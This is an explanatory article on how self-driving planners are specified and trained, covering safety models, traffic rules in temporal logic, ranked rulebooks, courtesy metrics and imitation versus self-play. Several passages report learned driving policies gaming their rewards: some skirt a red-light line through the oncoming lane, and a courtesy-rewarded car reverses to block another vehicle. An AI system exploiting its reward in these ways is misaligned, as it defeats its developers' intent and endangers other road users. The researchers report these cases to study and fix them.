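A manoeuvre can also satisfy RSS and still be inconsiderate. Under RSS, a car without priority may enter a junction if the car with priority can stop in time. With the values from the first row of the table, an oncoming car at 15 m/s needs 57 metres to stop. The nearer oncoming car in the left-turn example is 60 metres away, so by this rule the turning car could pull out and force it to brake. The requirement drawn up earlier forbids that turn, because the oncoming driver should never have to brake.

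Blame under RSS also differs from legal blame. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that the RSS rules have no legal basis because they do not derive from any national law. This doesn't affect the proof, but a developer cannot use it as evidence that the car drives lawfully.

### Stating the assumptions about others

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists common driving situations, such as following another vehicle, passing a cyclist, or crossing a junction with a blocked view. For each, it sets out the minimum assumptions that a safety model must include about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. An overview written shortly before publication defines this as behaviour that is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate (IEEE,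 2022).

For a car following another vehicle, developers must assume a maximum braking rate for the vehicle ahead, which is $b_f$ in RSS. The standard gives this maximum only as a symbol, so developers must find the number themselves. When IEEE prepared the overview, it knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. A German rule allowed developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a UN regulation on automated lane-keeping classed any braking above 5 m/s² by the automated car as an emergency manoeuvre.

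Research gives a wide range of pedestrian speeds to choose from. In measurements collected for the standard, average walking speeds at crossings range from 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, but the maximum running speed is 12.4 m/s, about as fast as any sprinter has ever run. A pedestrian standing 3 metres from the car's path would reach it in 2 seconds at 1.5 m/s and in about a quarter of a second at 12.4 m/s. A planner that assumed the higher speed would have to drive very slowly past every pavement with people on it.

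IEEE 3321, a companion document (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to find and validate suitable values. The main standard sets no pass or fail criteria for a given situation. IEEE's working group also places errors in perception and prediction outside its scope, and warns that the standard does not guarantee overall safety. The Zoox fault described earlier, a confident but wrong prediction about a car leaving a driveway, would fall outside that scope. The standard does provide a common list of assumptions, so a reviewer can ask two developers for the same numbers and see which has assumed gentler braking or slower pedestrians.

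### Turning a yielding rule into a formula

Keeping a safe distance is only part of driving safely. Maierhofer and colleagues cite German figures for 2019 in which following too closely caused 16.1% of car accidents, right-of-way mistakes caused 17.6%, and turning, reversing, U-turns and pulling out caused another 18.9%.

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translate a traffic rule in two steps. Codification gives the rule a logical structure, and concretization then gives each term a meaning that a computer can test. The logic is usually a temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". The operator $G$ means "at every moment from now on", and $F_{[0,1]}$ means "at some moment within the next second".

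German law requires a driver turning left to give way to oncoming traffic. In shortened form, the version by Maierhofer and colleagues is

$$G\big((\text{left}_e\wedge\text{oncoming}_o\wedge\neg\text{priority}_{e,o})\Rightarrow(\neg\text{inside}_e\vee G\,\text{safe}_{e,o})\big)$$

where $e$ is the automated car and $o$ is another car. At every moment, if $e$ is turning left, $o$ is oncoming and $e$ has no priority over it, then $e$ must either stay out of the junction or avoid endangering $o$ from then on. Most of the difficulty is in the last term, "safe", which combines three conditions about the area where the two paths cross:

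- While the turning car is in that area, the oncoming car must not be due to enter it within 1 second.
- The turning car must not make the oncoming car brake. The test for this is whether the oncoming car is within 15 metres and slowing by at least 1 m/s².
- Once the oncoming car has left the area, the turning car must wait half a second before entering.

In the left-turn example, pulling out in front of the nearer car breaks this rule, but waiting for that car to pass satisfies it with 3 seconds to spare.

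The researchers chose these fairly lenient thresholds themselves. At 15 m/s, a car covers 15 metres in one second. An oncoming driver who starts braking 40 metres away and finishes by 15 metres would not trigger the braking test, even though the turning car forced that driver to slow down. The formula also leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and blocked views, so for a left turn across a crosswalk it covers only the oncoming traffic.

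When Maierhofer and colleagues applied their rules to recorded traffic at two German junctions, nearly all drivers gave way correctly when turning left. About 90% kept the stop-sign rule, which requires drivers to stop before the line for three seconds. Most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign but still counted as keeping the rule, because in logic an "if" rule is kept whenever its condition doesn't arise. The compliance rate among drivers who did meet a stop sign must therefore have been lower. Some of them rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just past it.

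### Measuring how nearly a rule was broken

A yes-or-no check gives the same result for a car that clears the junction a tenth of a second short of the required margin as for one that causes a crash. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for continuous measurements, instead gives a number called robustness. If the rule requires at least 1 second to spare, the robustness is the time to spare minus 1. The turn with 3 seconds to spare scores +2. In the turn in front of the nearer car, that car arrives 1 second before the lane is clear, so the time to spare is −1 and the score is −1 − 1 = −2. A positive value means that the car kept the rule, and a value just above zero means that it nearly broke it.

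The robustness of a rule that must hold at every moment is the lowest value reached during the drive. The robustness of two conditions joined by "and" is the lower of their two values, and for "or" it is the higher. One number can therefore summarise a complicated rule, but it mixes units. A shortfall of half a second can be compared with one of 2 metres only after somebody decides how many metres should count as equal to one second.

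A path's worst moment may also be the wrong measure of how badly it breaks a rule. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 driving rules as formulas or objectives and tried alternative versions of some. Suppose one path comes 2 metres too close to another vehicle for a single time step, while a second comes half a metre too close for ten steps. The first is worse if each path is judged by its largest shortfall (2 against 0.5), but the second is worse if the shortfalls are added up (5 against 2). Chang and colleagues also had to fix the rule about staying on the road. Its score measured how much of the car was outside the drivable area, so it stopped rising once the whole car had left the road. They added a term for distance from the road.

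Robustness can stay positive until it is too late to avoid a violation. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck shortly before a sign that restricts overtaking. The car satisfies every rule over the few seconds that the planner considers. By the time the sign comes within that horizon, the car may not have room to finish overtaking or to drop back.

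### Words that resist translation

Many terms in the legal texts have no agreed measurement. A driver must not "endanger" oncoming traffic, must wait for a "safe gap", and must keep a "sufficient" distance. Under the Highway Code, drivers should also adapt their speed to the conditions. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, suggest that robustness helps with a word like "sufficient" because it supplies a margin. Robustness measures how far a car is from the threshold, but someone still has to choose that threshold.

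Researchers deal with these words in different ways. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) gives the Highway Code's "safe gap" its own symbol, which keeps the rule's structure but leaves open how many seconds are safe. To formalise German traffic rules, Maierhofer and colleagues consulted court decisions, legal commentaries and lawyers as well as the regulations. This is slower, but it lets a reviewer examine the reasons behind the formulas.

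A formula can also leave out part of the duty that a traffic rule imposes. The Highway Code gives road users who can do the most harm the greatest responsibility for reducing danger to others. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns this into selected situations in which the car must yield. A computer can check whether the car yields in those situations, but passing the check does not show that the car meets the general responsibility.

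### Ranking rules that conflict

If a van stops in a self-driving car's lane beside a solid line that drivers may not cross, and all the rules are absolute, the car may have to wait behind the van indefinitely. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) addressed such conflicts in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, with a method they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy.

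A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score, which is zero if the outcome complies and grows as the violation gets worse. A speed-limit rule, for example, might multiply the time spent above the limit by the largest excess, so that a car that has to speed does so as little as possible. When the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule first and moves down the list only to break ties.

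The table applies this to the van, with illustrative numbers and a required clearance of 1 metre. A rule against collisions takes priority over all the others, and the opposite lane is empty.

| Path | Remains blocked | Clearance shortfall | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | Yes | 0 m | 0 m |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | 0.6 m | 0 m |
| Cross the solid line | No | 0 m | 1.2 m |

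If getting past ranks first among these three rules, clearance second and the line third, the car crosses the line. If clearance ranks above the line instead, the car squeezes past, 40 centimetres from a door that may open. If getting past ranks last, the car waits. Censi and colleagues showed the same switch between crossing the line and squeezing past in planning experiments with a stationary vehicle.

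Under a strict ranking, any improvement on a higher rule, however small, outweighs any violation of a lower one. This is a weakness when a car approaches in the opposite lane. Crossing into that lane would now cause a collision, so the planner rejects that path. The next rule is to get past the van, so the planner squeezes by it instead of waiting a few seconds for the oncoming car. One remedy is to count the planner's car as blocked only after it has waited, say, 20 seconds. Rulebooks also let developers give rules equal rank and combine them in a weighted sum, but this brings back the trade-offs that ranking was supposed to make explicit.

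Ranking collisions by blame can make a crash worse. In another experiment, Censi and colleagues gave the planner data indicating that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions for which it was at fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues present this second ranking as capturing the idea behind RSS.

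There is some evidence that ranked rules can reflect human judgement. Chang and colleagues found that their ranked rules aligned well with a public dataset of people's preferences between driving paths. This supports the rankings for the kinds of choices in the dataset, but it is not a public decision about whether fault should outrank the force of a crash. Censi and colleagues thought that priorities involving safety and liability should be set through national or global regulation after public debate, not by engineers.

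Rule sets can also be incomplete. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules in 2019, and the company estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Even a listed rule may not be properly checked. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) evaluates paths against 25 rules, but its yielding rule is a rough test of proximity and speed. The software also never records a violation of its rules on turn signals and lane selection, so a car that never used its indicators could still get a perfect score for signalling.

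## Measuring consideration for other road users

A car can satisfy every rule in a rulebook and still make other people brake, wait or guess what it will do. Some researchers infer from a driver's movements how much weight the driver gives to other people's interests. Others measure the effect on those people directly, for example by how hard they had to brake.

### Weighing someone else's delay

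Social value orientation (SVO), the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes, comes from psychology. According to *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), it predicts charitable giving and cooperation in experiments. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle $\varphi$ in a driver's utility, the quantity that they assume the driver tries to maximise:

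$$U=\cos\varphi\cdot r_{\text{self}}+\sin\varphi\cdot r_{\text{other}}$$

The rewards $r$ decrease as delay, discomfort and danger increase. A driver at 0° is purely selfish, one at 45° weighs both people's rewards equally, and one at 90° cares only about the other person. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who gains from the other's loss.

Suppose a car is merging onto a motorway just ahead of another. Going first would delay the other driver by 3 seconds, while waiting would delay the merging car by 4. Counting each lost second as −1, going first scores $-3\sin\varphi$ and waiting scores $-4\cos\varphi$. The car therefore goes first when $\tan\varphi<4/3$, or $\varphi$ is below about 53°. At 45° it goes first, because its own wait would be longer than the delay it causes. If going first delayed the other driver by 6 seconds, the threshold would fall to about 34° and a car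 at 45° would wait.

The other driver faces the same choice in reverse and goes first when $\varphi$ is below about 37°. If both drivers are at 60°, both wait, and if both are at 20°, both go. The two thresholds add up to 90°, so exactly one driver gives way whenever the drivers' angles also add up to 90°.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, found a similar pattern in 3,456 short computer games in which one person controlled a pedestrian's speed and another controlled the speed of a car approaching the same crossing. In the best-coordinated games, the sum of the two players' angles quickly settled near 90°, while in games that ended in a collision it stayed below 90°. They calculated the angles only from speed and distance travelled, and the 96 players were competing for points, so the result is evidence only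 about a simple game, but it is still a good reason not to make a car as altruistic as possible.

It also matters for fleets, because two copies of one planner have the same $\varphi$. When Yang and colleagues had artificial players face copies of themselves, the copies scored much better if they considered who had the advantage in position or speed.

### Estimating φ from recorded traffic

Schwarting and colleagues estimate the angle $\varphi$ from the way a car moves. Their model treats traffic as a game in which each driver responds as well as possible to the others. For each candidate angle, the model predicts the path the driver would take. The best estimate is the angle whose predicted path is closest to the car's actual path.

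They tested this on 92 merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101, taken from NGSIM, a public collection of American traffic recordings. The model's rewards also came from NGSIM data.

| Prediction method | Squared position error, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes (baseline) | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to each other, all selfish | 0.947 |
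| Drivers respond to each other, best constant φ | 0.821 |
| Drivers respond to each other, φ updated during the merge | 0.753 |

The full method cut the error by about 25%, and 5 of those percentage points came from modelling the game without φ. Because the errors are squared, the typical distance between predicted and real positions fell by only about 13%.

The estimates changed within seconds. In one merge, the driver already in the lane looked selfish after 2 seconds, more prosocial after 5 as they dropped back to open a gap, and selfish again once the other car had merged. A personality trait wouldn't change that fast, and merging drivers also scored as more competitive than drivers already in the lane, so $\varphi$ is better understood here as describing what the driver is doing at that moment. It is useful for predicting whether a gap will open, but it is weak evidence of how considerate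 somebody is.

### Courtesy as an extra cost

A planner that counts the other driver's whole delay also counts delay that it did not cause. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, charge the car only for the difference it makes:

$$C=C_{\text{self}}+\lambda\,\max\{0,\ C_{\text{other}}-C_{\text{alt}}\}$$

Here $C_{\text{other}}$ is the other driver's cost given what the car does, $C_{\text{alt}}$ is that driver's cost in an alternative situation, and $\lambda$ is the weight on courtesy. In the merge, if the other driver would otherwise lose no time, the car goes first when $3\lambda<4$, or $\lambda<1.33$. If a slow truck would have delayed that driver by 2 of the 3 seconds anyway, only the remaining 1 second counts against the car. The car gets no reward for leaving the other driver better off than in the alternative.

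Sun and colleagues compare the human driver's situation with three alternatives: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as before. The choice of alternative can change who goes first. In one simulation, a human driver wants to turn right while the car approaches from the left, going straight. If the alternative is that the car is absent or helping, the human could have turned at once, so a courteous car slows down. If the alternative is that the car keeps its speed, the human would have had to slow down anyway, so a courteous car goes first.

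The formula cannot determine which of these is courteous, because that depends on who has priority at the junction. It makes sense to choose the alternative according to right of way, so that a car is penalized for taking someone else's turn but not for taking its own.

### Learning the weights from human drivers

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from people's behaviour to the costs that would explain it. In the version that Sun and colleagues use, the probability of a path falls exponentially as its cost rises, and an algorithm searches for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. For the merge, with lost seconds as the cost,

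$$P(\text{go first})=\frac{e^{-3\lambda}}{e^{-3\lambda}+e^{-4}}$$

The best-fitting $\lambda$ is 1 if recorded drivers go first in 73% of such merges, and 1.67 if they go first in 27%.

Sun and colleagues learned weights from 100 lane changes on Interstate 80 in California and tested them on another 53. One set of weights covered only speed, comfort, progress towards the new lane and safety. Adding a weight for courtesy produced paths that were closer to the human ones and left more room for the driver behind. The improvement held on the test lane changes, so it wasn't just the result of an extra parameter. But drivers may leave a large gap to avoid being hit from behind, and the courtesy weight would also reflect that self-interest.

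Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, define courtesy by how little a car changes what the other driver is likely to do:

$$\text{courtesy}=e^{-D},\qquad D=\sum_u P_{\text{absent}}(u)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{absent}}(u)}{P_{\text{present}}(u)}$$

The sum runs over the other driver's possible actions $u$. Suppose an oncoming driver would continue with 90% probability and brake with 10% probability if the autonomous car were absent. The car's courtesy is about 0.45 if it pulls out and changes those probabilities to 30% and 70%, and 1 if it waits and leaves them unchanged.

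They then estimated which of three motives best explained each driver's movements from moment to moment: self-interest, courtesy or "confidence" (a preference for making the other driver's next move easy to predict). The data covered 219 pairs of cars at three roundabouts. The table shows the share of time each motive dominated.

| Drivers | Self-interest | Courtesy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
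| US, entering at stop signs | 27% | 49% | 23% |
| US, already in the same roundabout | 46% | 43% | 9% |
| US, entering at yield signs | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Germany, entering at yield signs | about 35% | 14% | 51% |

Wang, Sun and colleagues conclude that people show great courtesy even when they lack the right of way. However, drivers entering the roundabout have to give way, and anyone who does so doesn't disturb other traffic and therefore scores as courteous, whatever the motive. The 43% among drivers who had priority is more surprising. They scored as courteous by leaving the roundabout quickly so that others could enter, which also suited them.

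The difference between the two countries is based on 25 pairs at one American roundabout and 26 at one German one, and layout or traffic volume could explain it as easily as culture. It is poor evidence about German drivers in general, but it is a reason to measure local driving before using a planner's courtesy weight in another country.

In the same team's simulations, a courteous car braked for a car ahead of it but sped up when it was in front, to clear the way. Compared with a selfish car, it kept a larger average distance (10.3 metres against 8.7) and resolved the encounter slightly sooner.

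### Motives that movements do not reveal

Suppose the merging driver is at 60° but rushing to a hospital, so each of the driver's own seconds counts double. Waiting now counts as a loss of 8 instead of 4, and the driver goes first. An observer who assumes the driver weights time normally will conclude that $\varphi$ is below 53°. Only the ratio of $\tan\varphi$ to urgency affects the choice, so this driver behaves like an unhurried one at 41°. Observing more merges from the same trip would not distinguish the two drivers.

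Inattention causes errors in both directions. A driver who never notices the merging car leaves it no room and looks selfish. But drivers who choose at random go first half the time, so the formula above gives them $\lambda=1.33$ and makes them look more considerate than someone who counts everybody's delay equally. The economics paper *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) reports experimental evidence that making a choice harder can change how altruistic people appear, and concludes that estimates of social preferences that ignore this are probably biased.

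Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SocialDriveGen* that a single angle also fails to distinguish a selfish driver, who protects their own safety, from a reckless one, who disregards everyone's safety, including their own. They add that drivers usually can't know each other's goals, so a driver can consider another driver's safety and comfort but not their plans.

Drivers can also look selfish when they use their right of way. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) applies a similar score, in which zero means purely selfish, to left turns. When the turning driver gave way, that driver averaged 0.19 and the driver going straight averaged 0.02, even though everybody expects a driver with a green light to continue steadily through it.

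### Counting the burden directly

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue against inferring how altruistic people are from how they drive, because urgency affects driving so strongly that it is unfair to judge people's ethics from the data. They propose measuring how often and how badly a car violates other people's right of way.

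Their measure gives each vehicle a protected rectangle in front of it, as wide as the vehicle and with length

$$L=\frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+k\rho}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $a_{\max}$ its maximum braking, $\rho$ the density of traffic and $k$ a constant. On an empty road, a car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² has a protected length of 14 metres. The length shrinks in dense traffic. During training, the planner loses reward when it encroaches on another vehicle's rectangle.

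This approach is easier to defend because it requires no guess about motives. However, the rectangle depends on the other vehicle's current speed. If the car pulls out and an oncoming driver brakes early from 15 to 7.5 m/s, the protected length falls to 3.5 metres. The car may then never enter the rectangle, in which case no violation is counted because the other driver was cautious. Wang, Yu and colleagues also tested their planner only in a simulator, among cars driven by the simulator's autopilot, so the results do not show whether real drivers would feel better treated.

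Testers can calculate several simpler measures from recorded movements.

| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Post-encroachment time | $t_{\text{second arrives}}-t_{\text{first leaves}}$ | Whether somebody had to brake to create the gap |
| Forced braking | $\max(0,\ b_{\text{actual}}-b_{\text{alone}})$ | Swerving, worry, and delay without hard braking |
| Right-of-way violation rate | $N_{\text{violations}}/N_{\text{encounters}}$ | Severity, and driving that is lawful but inconsiderate |
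| Blocking time | $\sum_t n_t\,\Delta t$ | Good reasons to wait, and people who gave up and went another way |

Post-encroachment time runs from the moment one road user leaves the place where two paths cross until the other reaches it. For forced braking, $b_{\text{actual}}$ is the other driver's hardest braking and $b_{\text{alone}}$ is an estimate of what it would have been without the car. The violation rate counts only encounters in which another road user had priority. Blocking time adds up $n_t$, the number of road users the car holds up when it could safely go, over time steps of length $\Delta t$.

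In the left-turn example, a car that waits for the first oncoming vehicle to pass before turning has a post-encroachment time of 3 seconds to the next vehicle and forces nobody to brake. If the car turns at once, the first vehicle is 60 metres away, travelling at 15 m/s, and would arrive a second before the lane is clear. Its driver must brake at 1.2 m/s² or more immediately, or at least 1.9 m/s² after a one-second reaction. If that driver slows enough to arrive 3 seconds after the lane clears, the post-encroachment time is also 3 seconds, so only the forced braking distinguishes the rude turn from the considerate one.

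A car that never pulls out would score perfectly on the first three measures in the table, but it would hold up the traffic behind it. If it passes up safe gaps for 20 seconds with four cars behind it, it adds 80 vehicle-seconds of blocking time. Any scale of driving style, such as the aggressive to ultra-conservative scale used in tests in Michigan, therefore needs evidence of both this delay and the burdens covered by the first three measures.

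Research on mobile robots has run into the same difficulty. *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (2025) finds that common measures based on distance, speed and personal space do not directly capture cooperation. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) notes that people often make up for a public robot's poor navigation by doing most of the collision avoidance. It therefore measures how much each party contributes to resolving a conflict and how much each party's actions intensify it. In the rude left turn, only the oncoming driver acts to resolve the conflict.

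Finding out who caused a conflict helps measure consideration only if the developer then examines the conflicts the car caused. In *Risk-based Socially-Compliant Behavior Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Lyu, Luo and Dolan describe a system that calculates whose motion contributed most to a sudden rise in risk and modifies the car's behaviour only when the other vehicle was responsible. It does not modify the car's own sudden lane changes, because some are necessary, for instance to reach an exit. A measure of consideration has to include those lane changes because they burden other people.

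### Asking the people nearby

In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) put 20 people, in pairs, into a virtual-reality driving simulator. They told the participants that they would meet only each other at a motorway merge, but the other car was automated in half of the trials.

By the usual measures, the automated car did about as well as a human. The merging order differed only slightly. There were 11 collisions in 400 trials with the automated car and 3 in 400 with a human, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, participants watched the automated car for longer and felt safe less often at the end of the merge. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and some called the automated ones aggressive or unpredictable. Most of the 13 reported becoming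 more cautious, while others tried to get ahead.

The experiment tested one research controller, mostly on students and researchers, in simulated cars without mirrors. It isn't evidence about any robotaxi on the road, but it does show that people can notice a difference unprompted even when merging outcomes are similar. If drivers keep away from a car because it is unpredictable, their caution will also reduce its recorded conflicts.

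Observer ratings do not directly measure how a planner affects other road users. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of rare situations, trained raters scored three possible paths in each scene and deducted points for violations. The raters can recognize a dangerous path, but they are not the road users who would have to brake for it. *NTR* (2026) explains that a planner's own path receives the rating of the nearest rated path, reduced if it lies too far away.

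### When courtesy becomes a training target

Open-loop tests measure how closely a planner follows human paths. This is an even less direct sign of courtesy, because it penalises a planner for leaving a larger gap than the recorded driver did. Sun and colleagues warn that weights learned from people may not be the ones we want a car to use.

Imitation can also fail to reproduce the coordination behind good driving. Yang and colleagues trained some artificial players to imitate the human games and gave one other player three explicit principles: keep the outcome predictable, complement the other player's $\varphi$, and respect whoever has the advantage. The player with explicit principles did better than every imitator, and when paired with people, it achieved a joint score 43% higher than pairs of humans did. The imitator trained only on the best-coordinated games did worse than those trained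 on a wider range, perhaps because it never saw how players recover from a bad start.

Developers can instead put consideration into the training reward, as *RACE-SM* (2024) does with SVO for motorway merges. The planner may then raise its score in ways nobody intended. Sun and colleagues simulated a car whose lane was blocked, with a human driver approaching in the opposite lane and another vehicle behind. The car was courteous only to the human driver, so delaying the other vehicle did not count against it. When courtesy had a high enough weight, the car reversed to block the vehicle behind and keep it out of the human's way. Sun and colleagues call this "truly collaborative behavior", though perhaps impractical on real roads.

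Comparing the car's behavior with the alternative of carrying on as before has a similar weakness. Once the car has begun to push in, continuing to push in is the alternative, so it is scored as having no effect on others. Developers can close some of these loopholes by counting everyone affected and choosing the alternative before the encounter begins. They can also keep at least one measure, such as blocking time, out of the reward, so testers have a check the planner was not trained to satisfy.

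## Training the planner and recognising its typical failures

How developers train a planner affects how it fails around other people. A planner trained on recordings may sit at a green light because it is already stopped. One trained against copies of itself may pull out in front of a driver who has priority. Engineers who know these patterns can look for them in driving logs before they cause a crash.

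### Imitation and drift

Imitation treats driving as a prediction problem. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use the standard version, which minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the car could observe at time $t$, $a_t$ is what the human driver did, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to that action. A time step adds 0.11 to the loss if the network assigned the human's action a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if it assigned 10%.

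The loss ignores how the network distributes the remaining probability among other actions. If the human braked gently for a pedestrian, a network that otherwise favoured braking harder can get the same penalty as one that favoured accelerating. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that a model can predict paths accurately without accounting for things people value, such as yielding to pedestrians and keeping safe gaps.

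Recordings of good drivers also contain few examples of a car half a metre out of position. A small error can therefore put the car in a state that the recordings don't cover, where the planner's next error is likely to be larger. Suppose the planner errs at 1 step in 1,000 in states the recordings cover but, in the worst case, at every step after its first error. Over 10 seconds at ten steps a second, it would make about 4.9 errors on average when driving by itself. An open-loop test would find only 0.1, because it puts the car back on the human's path at every step.

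One remedy is to disturb the training data so that the planner practises recovering. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues did this at Motional (*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) with a planner that later drove on the Las Vegas Strip. In 10-second closed-loop tests, the version trained with a little noise scored 0.925 for safety, compared with 0.850 for the version trained without noise. The two versions' average distances from the human path were almost identical (2.290 and 2.289), so a developer who looked only at distance would have missed the improvement.

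Another remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples. The planner drives, an expert supplies the right action for the states it reaches, and the developer adds these examples to the data and retrains the planner. In *Visually-guided motion planning for autonomous driving from interactive demonstrations*, Pérez-Dattari, Brito and colleagues (2022) point out that people find it hard to demonstrate good driving in a car they only partly control. They let the human watch instead, and take over completely when the car drives badly.

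### Shortcuts in the recordings

Suppose a recording shows a car waiting 20 seconds at a red light and then pulling away. At ten steps a second, the action changes once in 200 steps, so a network that repeats the previous action is right 99.5% of the time but would never pull away if it were driving the car.

A network can also learn to use the car's own speed as a shortcut. A stationary car in the recordings is nearly always still stationary a tenth of a second later, so speed predicts the next action about as well as the traffic light does. Phan-Minh and colleagues tagged 29% of their 182,032 training and test scenarios as "stopped", so a network has many examples from which to learn this pattern. The shortcut is more dangerous when the car is moving, because the car may continue past a pedestrian simply because it was already in motion.

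Removing the car's history from the planner's inputs can make the ride less comfortable. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed the input that linked each candidate path to the last second of driving, the comfort score fell from 0.840 to 0.697. It is better to keep the input and test how the planner uses it, for example by changing the light from red to green while holding the recorded speed and past motion fixed. If the plan doesn't change, the planner isn't using the light.

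### Reward design

Reinforcement learning avoids copying these habits, but the developer has to assign a numerical reward or penalty to everything that matters. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) list all of theirs in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained policies (networks that choose the car's actions) on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy one. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches and loses $C(1+0.1v)$ points for hitting another vehicle at $v$ metres per second. Smaller terms cover harsh acceleration, lane position, heading and whether the car keeps moving.

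Each simulated car gets its own $C$ between 0 and 1, so the traffic includes careful and careless drivers. At $C=1$, a car loses 2 points for a collision at 10 m/s, as much as it earns for reaching eight waypoints. At $C=0.1$ it loses only 0.2 points and earns 0.25 per waypoint, so crashing raises its score if that gets it to one more waypoint. For testing, Sisask and colleagues set the penalties to their highest values.

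The researchers also penalised crossing a red light's stop line, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction, and some cars learned to go round it through the oncoming lane. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in a separate simulator, and about 16% were of this kind. The rest occurred because that simulator also penalised cars that had crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turned red. The violation count alone would not have distinguished dangerous driving round the line from a difference in how violations were defined.

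### Manners that work only with copies

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the cars, so each car's partners improve as it does. Sisask and colleagues trained a policy this way without rewarding it for yielding at stop lines, partly because they had no general way to compute whether a car had yielded. They then tested it in 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one encounter.

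When two copies of the same policy meet at a junction, either car can go first as long as the other yields. But a human driver on the main road expects to go first and may not brake if the policy pulls out. Testing the policy only against copies of itself can't reveal this problem, however many junctions it clears without a crash.

The same policy stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14%, passed behind the person in 71% and passed in front in 15%. Passing close behind worked in training because the simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths and never turned back.

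Cornelisse and colleagues measured what happens when a self-play policy meets recorded human traffic. Their reward was minimal: +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They then added a penalty for departing from human habits:

$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_o\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o))\big]$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, $\tau$ is a network that imitates a small sample of human driving, and $\pi$ is the policy in training. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the action probabilities of $\tau$ and $\pi$ differ, as in the courtesy score described earlier. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly human habits influence training.

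| 10,000 test scenarios with replayed humans | Self-play only | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions caused by the policy | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reaching the goal without either problem | 96.7% | 96.8% |

The last row also counts collisions that the policy didn't cause. The drop in collisions matters most to other people, but it is hard to see in this row because more departures from the road nearly cancel it out. At-fault collisions also became milder. With the best human-anchored policy, 2% of them involved a change in speed above 15 mph, compared with 23% for self-play alone. On 200 especially difficult scenarios, the anchored policies still caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of cases.

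An imitation-based model trained on 52 days of driving had the most human-like motion in the comparison but still caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios. The humans in these scenarios were replayed from recordings and could not react to any of the policies, so Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far the results carry over to real roads.

### Proposing several paths and choosing one

Suppose a pallet lies in the middle of a wide one-way street. Half the recorded drivers pass 2 metres to the left and half 2 metres to the right. A network that outputs a single sideways position $y$ and trains on squared error will minimise

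$$\tfrac{1}{2}(y-2)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(y+2)^2=y^2+4$$

which is smallest at $y=0$, straight into the pallet. Each recorded path was good, but their average is a crash.

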